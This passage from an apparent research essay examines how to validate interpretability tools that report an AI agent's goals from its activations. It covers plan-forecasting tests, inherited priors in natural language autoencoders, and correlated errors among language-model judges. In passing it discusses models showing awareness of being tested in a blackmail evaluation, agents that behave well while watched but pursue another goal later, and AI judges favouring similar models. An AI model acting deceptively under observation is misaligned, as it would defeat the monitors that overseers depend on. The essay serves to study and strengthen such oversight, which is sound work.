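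Even a faithful interpreter would fail an intervention test if the change didn't have the intended effect on the agent. If rewriting a prompt didn't make it seem less artificial to the model, for example, the correct report would stay the same. The autoencoder also missed some explicit awareness of being tested. On an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, this awareness appeared less often in the autoencoder's descriptions than it did explicitly in the model's responses. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement of awareness didn't mention a test.

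### Forecasting what the agent will do

A report of an agent's goal should help someone predict its behaviour in situations they haven't seen. They can then check the prediction against what the agent does, so nobody has to supply a label.

Researchers were judging translations by their effect on a listener before today's interpreters existed. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein studied agents that learn to send each other vectors as messages. They treated a vector and an English sentence as having the same meaning if both would lead a listener to the same belief about the world. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz added a causal requirement in *Explainability via Causal Self-Talk* (2022). They trained an agent to send itself messages over time that both explained its behaviour and helped to produce it, so people could control the agent by changing the messages.

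Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, test an agent's account of its plan before it acts. Their method, Somniloquy, builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans by predicting a series of internal states. During training, a program that can see the true state of the environment describes what happened in each stretch of play, and a translator learns to produce that description from the agent's internal states. The test then has three steps:

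1. The agent plans 16 steps ahead, and the translator describes the plan in words.
2. The agent carries out the plan.
3. The program describes what actually happened, and the researchers measure how much the two descriptions overlap.

The overlap was consistently high in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and somewhat lower and more variable in a simulated kitchen. In a third environment, teleporters sent the agent to random places, so a reasonable plan could still turn out wrong. There, Barker and Leonetti translated 30 plans from each starting point and found that the frequency of each destination matched its true probability only fairly well.

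Barker and Leonetti point out that they can't tell a bad translation from a bad plan. If the agent wrongly expects to find a cup in the cupboard, a faithful translation will be that it is going to pick up a cup, and the test will count this as an error. Dreamer can turn its internal states back into images, so researchers could look for translation errors by comparing the translation with the images the agent expected to see.

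An unfaithful translator can pass the test if the agent's behaviour is predictable. In the Crafter experiments, every episode of a training run took place in the same world. A translator could therefore learn what usually happens after the agent reaches a certain spot, and describe that instead of the agent's plan. To rule this out, researchers would need pairs of cases in which the agent starts from the same place with different plans.

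Somniloquy can also give an agent a goal. Barker and Leonetti rewarded an agent, inside its own model of a small grid, for reaching states whose translation included a phrase such as going to the red key. After 100 rounds of training, the agent reached the right object every time in the real grid, for all four goals they tried. This is a hard test of the translator, because the agent would have learned to seek out any state that the translator wrongly described as reaching the key. However, the grid was simple and never changed.

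A plan covers what the agent will do next, while a goal should also explain what it would do in different circumstances. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* uses the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason. If the tree is the real reason, the car should go straight when researchers edit it out of the image. A stated reason can be consistent with the action and still fail this test.

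Denamganaï applied the same logic to natural language autoencoders. He gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and ran each question again without the hint to see whether the answer changed. For comparison, he used cases where the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike. A linear probe on the model's activations could tell them apart, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers of those descriptions gained at most 8% over the floor. He also had to remove a shortcut, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, and anyone who knew the right answers could have scored an AUC of 0.82 without any information about the model.

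Reports can also lead to predictions about what caused an agent's behavior. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the message indicated this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and later found such examples. A false report would probably not have led them to these examples, although they may have followed other reports without finding anything.

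A simple test for the crystal agents uses the agent that collects the heaviest crystal but that the describer labels "green". The researchers give a forecaster, either a person or a model, a report and a set of new grids in which the heaviest crystal is never green, and ask which of five crystals the agent will take first. The forecaster is right 88% of the time with the report "the heaviest crystal" and 2% of the time with the describer's label. A report about some other agent gives 22%, which serves as the floor. By Denamganaï's formula, the true report has a gain of (0.88 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22), or about 85%. An interpreter that imitated the describer would report "green" and so do worse than the floor.

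As when they check a label, the researchers need grids in which rival goals predict different actions. The forecaster also needs all the information relevant to the agent's choice. If the new grids didn't show the crystals' weights, the forecaster couldn't use even a true report. And even if the report is right, the agent may misjudge which crystal is heaviest or fail to reach it.

Accurate forecasts are good evidence that a report is true, but they don't show how the interpreter arrived at it. An interpreter that inferred the goal from the agent's past moves would lead to forecasts as good as those from one that read the goal directly. The difference would matter if an agent behaved well while watched but had a different goal for later, because its past moves would give no sign of that goal. To test for this, the researchers can change the goal inside the agent, record the interpreter's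 report before the agent acts on the new goal, and then let the agent move.

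## How pretrained models' priors distort the result

In many validation studies, the interpreter, the describer and the agent are all language models trained on much the same human text, so they share expectations about what people and programs usually want. This shared prior can raise or lower agreement between the interpreter and the describer, depending on which model it influences and how ordinary the agent's goal is.

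### Three places where a prior enters

Suppose the agent is a language model playing a text version of the crystal game, in which it collects crystals for a jeweller. An interpreter that reads little from the activations can still report "the most valuable crystal", because jewellers usually want valuable things. If that is the agent's goal, the guess raises agreement with the describer's labels, and the score overstates how much the interpreter reads. If the agent has learned to collect the cheapest crystal, the same guess lowers agreement, and the score may understate how much information the activations contain. The interpreter that Li and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake when it guessed people's countries from their names.

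A question can make guessing easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an interpreter asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can simply give a plausible answer. When they asked one of their question-answering interpreters about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an irrelevant reason about how memorable a brand name was.

If the describer is a language model, it may make the same guesses as the interpreter. It might watch the jeweller's agent take a cheap crystal, assume the agent made a mistake, and write "the most valuable crystal". An interpreter that guesses the same way will match this false label, and one that correctly reports "the cheapest crystal" will be marked wrong. The risk is smaller when the describer only rephrases an instruction, as o1-preview did for Pan and colleagues, than when it has to infer a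 goal from behaviour.

The agent's own prior affects which goals the test covers. A pretrained agent tends to have goals that human text often describes and has familiar names for, such as pleasing a user or winning a game. High agreement on such agents may be genuine, but it overstates how well the interpreter would do on a goal with no familiar name. The agent's prior can also lower agreement, because an agent may keep a familiar goal that its label omits. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, went out of its way to collect useless keys. If the scoring allows only one goal per agent, an interpreter that correctly reports "collect the key" gets no credit.

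| Whose prior | Agreement is too high when | Agreement is too low when |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter's | The goal is typical and the interpreter guesses it | The goal is atypical and the interpreter reports a typical one |
| Describer's | The describer and the interpreter guess the same wrong goal | The describer guesses and the interpreter reads the true goal |
| Agent's | The test covers only goals that are easy to name | The agent has a familiar goal that the label leaves out |

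### What an interpreter inherits from its first examples

Natural language autoencoders are useful for studying the interpreter's prior because researchers can change part of it and see what remains. These autoencoders learn to rebuild activations from descriptions, after a warm start in which they learn to imitate descriptions written by another model. For the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. Claude was given only the text, so its lists were guesses. The researchers write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases.

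During the warm start, the autoencoders learned from Claude's summaries to write short paragraphs with bold headings, and they kept this style throughout their later training. Šekrst and Geld point out that the later training includes a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's choice of words moves away from what it was after the warm start.

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested whether the content of the guesses also lasts. They used Anthropic's published code to train several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, varying only Claude's guesses between them. The autoencoder trained with ordinary guesses explained 70% of the variance in the activations.

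In the first variant, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Qwen presumably would not mention Carthage on its own, so any mention must come from the guesses. After the warm start, the autoencoder reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good reconstruction, removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 updates.

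The second variant made the sentiment harder to remove. Claude wrote a love of Carthage into each guess, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 updates, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 updates 0.6% did. At the end, 2 descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it, one of them about Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection. The researchers attribute the decline to the 150-token limit on descriptions, because words that didn't help to rebuild the activation took up space that other words could use.

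For the third variant, they told Claude to work out the important features of each text and then write related statements that were false. After training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split the autoencoder's descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judge whether each was true of the text. They call claims that pass "plausible" rather than true, because nobody can check them against Qwen's computation.

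| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's guesses, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained by the finished autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the autoencoder that started from false guesses reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training made its claims slightly more truthful and made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less truthful.

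A few true details may account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was making things up, it usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. The last paragraph of a description covers those words, and it affects the reconstruction most. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each ordinary guess reached 0.67. The false claims may also have helped. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim about recipes and another about court cases, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which text.

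Together, the three variants suggest that training removes inherited content that is useless for reconstruction but leaves content that varies with the input, whether or not it is true. A prior about goals probably produces content that varies with the input. If the interpreter writes "wants to please the customer" for every customer-service prompt, the reconstructor can use that phrase to infer what sort of prompt the agent was reading, so training could keep the habit even if the agent has a different goal.

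These experiments used one fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's standard setup for that model. Even the ordinary autoencoder's claims were mostly implausible, whereas the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about a text's theme 64% of the time and about details 24%. A better autoencoder might be less dependent on its first guesses. The claims concerned the text the model was reading, so the experiments didn't measure false claims about goals.

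Truthfulness did decline in other models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. By the end of training, the text did not support 78% to 84% of claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders, so the rise may be specific to smaller models or shorter training.

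But the descriptions also became more informative about each text. Lek and colleagues paired nearly identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a judge model who lent the book. At the start of training, the judge gave the right answer roughly two to three times as much probability when it saw the matching description as when it saw the description of the other text. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio rose to between three and eleven. A guess based only on the topic would be the same for both texts, so it can't explain the improvement. Training can evidently increase both how much correct information an interpreter extracts and how much it invents.

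### Language models make the same mistakes

A describer's wrong labels do the most damage when the interpreter makes the same mistakes, and language models share mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second, harder set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

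Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, but those are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

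Adding more models to a panel of describers therefore helps less than one would hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

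where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In his main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. Across three datasets, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes, and the corresponding figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8.

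Models also judge answers from similar models more generously. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures the similarity of two models with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which compares how often they agree with how often they would agree if they had the same accuracy but made their mistakes independently. For two models that are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

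Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that reflects quality, because good models resemble good judges. When they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

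An interpreter and a describer that both started from Qwen models would be especially prone to this bias. The bias can also count against a good interpreter. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones, because a judge gives no credit for a correct answer when its own answer is different. An interpreter more accurate than its describer could therefore score lower than one that repeated the describer's mistakes.

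Results from 2026 show that the usual precautions have limited effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of tests on child safety, analysed 7,489 decisions by judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. Judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each model was. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, found that the bias hardly depended on whether judges could see the models' names, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard. Revealing them reduced the bias by about 8%. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they favour.

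Judges of different kinds may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper type of judge called a decision model. In 82 of the 83 cases where the decision model was confident and wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels in those cases may be wrong, so a label is worth checking whenever every judge disagrees with it.

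These studies concern exam questions, medical answers and similar tasks, so their figures may not apply to labelling an agent's goals. The effect should be smaller when the describer has a reliable record of the goal than when it has to guess.

### Typical and atypical goals

Scoring typical and unusual goals separately can reveal differences that an average hides. In an invented example, researchers build 100 language-model agents, each for a different text version of the crystal game. Eighty have goals that the setting suggests, such as collecting the most valuable crystal for a jeweller. The other 20 have unexpected goals, such as collecting the cheapest crystal. The baseline is an input-only guesser.

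| | 80 typical goals | 20 atypical goals | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| Input-only guesser | 90% | 5% | 73% |
| Gain from activations | 5 points | 25 points | 9 points |

The interpreter's overall score is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%, only 9 points above the 73% that a model without activations gets. Access to the activations adds 5 points on typical goals and 25 on atypical ones, so more than half of the overall gain comes from the fifth of agents with atypical goals.

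On typical goals, the guesser misjudges 8 agents and the interpreter 4, so the activations help eliminate half of the errors. On atypical goals, the guesser misjudges 19 and the interpreter 14, so the activations help eliminate only about a quarter. The larger gain on atypical goals therefore doesn't show that the interpreter reads them better. The gain on typical goals is smaller mainly because guessing leaves fewer errors to correct.

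The overall score also depends on the mix of agents. With 95 typical goals and 5 atypical ones, the same interpreter would score about 92%. With 50 of each, it would score 62.5%. For finding agents with unexpected goals, the relevant figure is the 30% accuracy on atypical goals. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 reports, 6 of them correct, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%.

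How the interpreter fails also matters. Suppose in 12 of its 14 failures on atypical goals, it reports the goal that the setting suggests. An auditor would then receive a false but reassuring report about 12 of the 20 agents with atypical goals, or 60%. An output of "unclear" in those cases would be much safer.

The researchers should decide which goals are typical before they see the interpreter's reports. They could ask several language models to guess each goal from the agent's input and call a goal atypical if none of them guesses it. They should use a different model as the baseline guesser, because any of the first models would automatically score zero on the goals they had all failed to guess.

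The guesser also needs to be strong, because a weak one can make activations seem to reveal hidden information that a better reader could get from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the questions, it did better with an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both were given only the text, so much of the descriptions' apparent advantage could disappear with Opus 4.8 as the guesser.

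### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to assign goals against expectation, as Li and colleagues did with facts about people in their shuffled dataset. Researchers can list five possible goals and choose one at random for each agent, whatever its setting. A guess based on the setting then has only a 20% chance of being right. Random choice is better than always reversing the expected goal, because an interpreter trained on reversed goals could learn to report the opposite of whatever seems likely.

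Agents may not fully learn an unnatural goal. Plunkett and colleagues' models, for instance, may have kept a common-sense preference for larger flats. Researchers validating an interpreter therefore have to check every label against the agent's behaviour. If they drop the agents that fail, they will probably drop more agents with odd goals than with ordinary ones, and guessing will score well again. They should rerun the guesser on the agents that remain. An odd goal may also need more fine-tuning, which could leave a trace that is easier to read than that of a naturally acquired goal.

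Measuring agreement before training takes little extra work, because researchers only have to test copies of the interpreter that they save along the way. Without those earlier scores, they would credit reconstruction training with skills the interpreter had already learned from the warm start, such as most of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's skill at classification questions. Bazzani and Mossing tracked 12 training runs this way. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 updates, but the scores for the methods a model uses to solve maths problems and for the periods of books then fell while reconstruction continued to improve.

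An interpreter's score after a warm start reflects more than its prior, because the warm start already teaches it to use activations. Giving the warm-started interpreter activations from the wrong agents would show how much of its score comes from guessing. Later gains may come from better guessing as well as better reading of the activations, so researchers need to repeat this control at the end of training.

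Training interpreters from several starting points can reveal goals that come from the starting examples. If one autoencoder starts from Claude's guesses and another from a different model's guesses, a goal that appears in only one autoencoder's output may have come from its starting examples. This takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips for the reinforcement learning of an autoencoder on a 27-billion-parameter model, so four starting points would take six days on the same hardware. Agreement among the four would still be weaker evidence than it seems, because the models that produced the guesses probably have many of the same priors, and all four autoencoders would be copies of the same agent.

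Changing what training rewards takes fewer resources. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 updates, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made them vague and heavily hedged. Lek and colleagues instead rewarded descriptions that help a second model remove noise from an activation. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, the third open model. Both methods reduce fabricated claims about the text, but neither checks claims about the agent's goal, which the text may not mention.

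A describer that isn't a language model avoids some shared errors. A program can record which crystal an agent took without relying on assumptions about what jewellers usually want. But it can label only goals that someone has defined in code, so it is of little use for a goal like "make the user emotionally attached". People can label such goals, and Kohli's figures suggest that their errors are less correlated than those of models. But people are slower and cost more. They also have expectations of their own, and the models learned theirs from text that people wrote.

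Small models trained from scratch, such as the crystal networks, have no pretrained prior, so any goal they have comes from training that the researchers control. The interpreter still has a prior, because it needs a pretrained language model to write its reports. Using a small agent also makes the interpreter harder to build. A copy of a small network that plays a grid game can't write sentences, so the interpreter has to be a different model, and Li and colleagues had little success training one model to read another's activations. Good results on small networks also wouldn't show how well an interpreter reads a large pretrained agent, whose goals may be mixed up with everything else it learned from human text.

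### When a prior is legitimate evidence

A good interpreter should arguably use its prior. A doctor reading a blurred X-ray considers which diseases are common, and is right more often as a result. Similarly, if most agents have typical goals, an interpreter that leans towards typical goals will make fewer mistakes than one that ignores how common each goal is.

The prior also helps an interpreter generalise. An interpreter can report "the cheapest crystal" without having seen that answer in training only because pretraining gave it the meaning of "cheapest". In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some autoencoders without a warm start began to produce garbled text even as their reconstruction improved. Methods that don't read activations into words have priors too. *Priors in time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard sparse autoencoders assume concepts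 occur independently over time, which is not true of language models.

These are good reasons to keep the prior, but they don't make a guess faithful, because a guess based on the setting would be the same whatever the agent's internal state was. The prior is also least reliable where people most need the interpreter. They examine an agent closely because something about it may be unusual, but the prior comes mostly from ordinary cases.

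A reasonable expectation also misled some auditors in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test with the fictitious Oxford study. The documents about the study were in the model's pretraining data, and auditors that could search only that data did better than auditors that could search all the training data. The second group apparently assumed that misbehaviour comes from later stages of training, and mainly searched the data from those stages.

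An auditor may also count the prior twice. Suppose the auditor and the interpreter both start with odds of 9 to 1 that the jeweller's agent's goal is the most valuable crystal rather than the cheapest. The agent's activations are four times as likely if its goal is the cheapest. The correct odds are now 9 to 4 in favour of the most valuable, so the interpreter is right to report "the most valuable crystal". But an auditor who sees only this report will become more confident that this is the goal, although the activations were evidence against it.

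The auditor can avoid this if the interpreter gives probabilities. Here it gives "cheapest" a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. When it is given activations from many other agents instead of this agent's, it gives "cheapest" 10% on average. Converting both probabilities to odds and dividing the first by the second gives (4/9)/(1/9) = 4, which is the strength of the evidence in the activations. The auditor can combine that with whatever prior suits the agent, which may give bad goals a higher probability than the interpreter's prior does. The calculation depends on well-calibrated probabilities, and the activation oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested came closest to that when they chose from a list of candidates, so the auditor has to include the unusual goals in the list.
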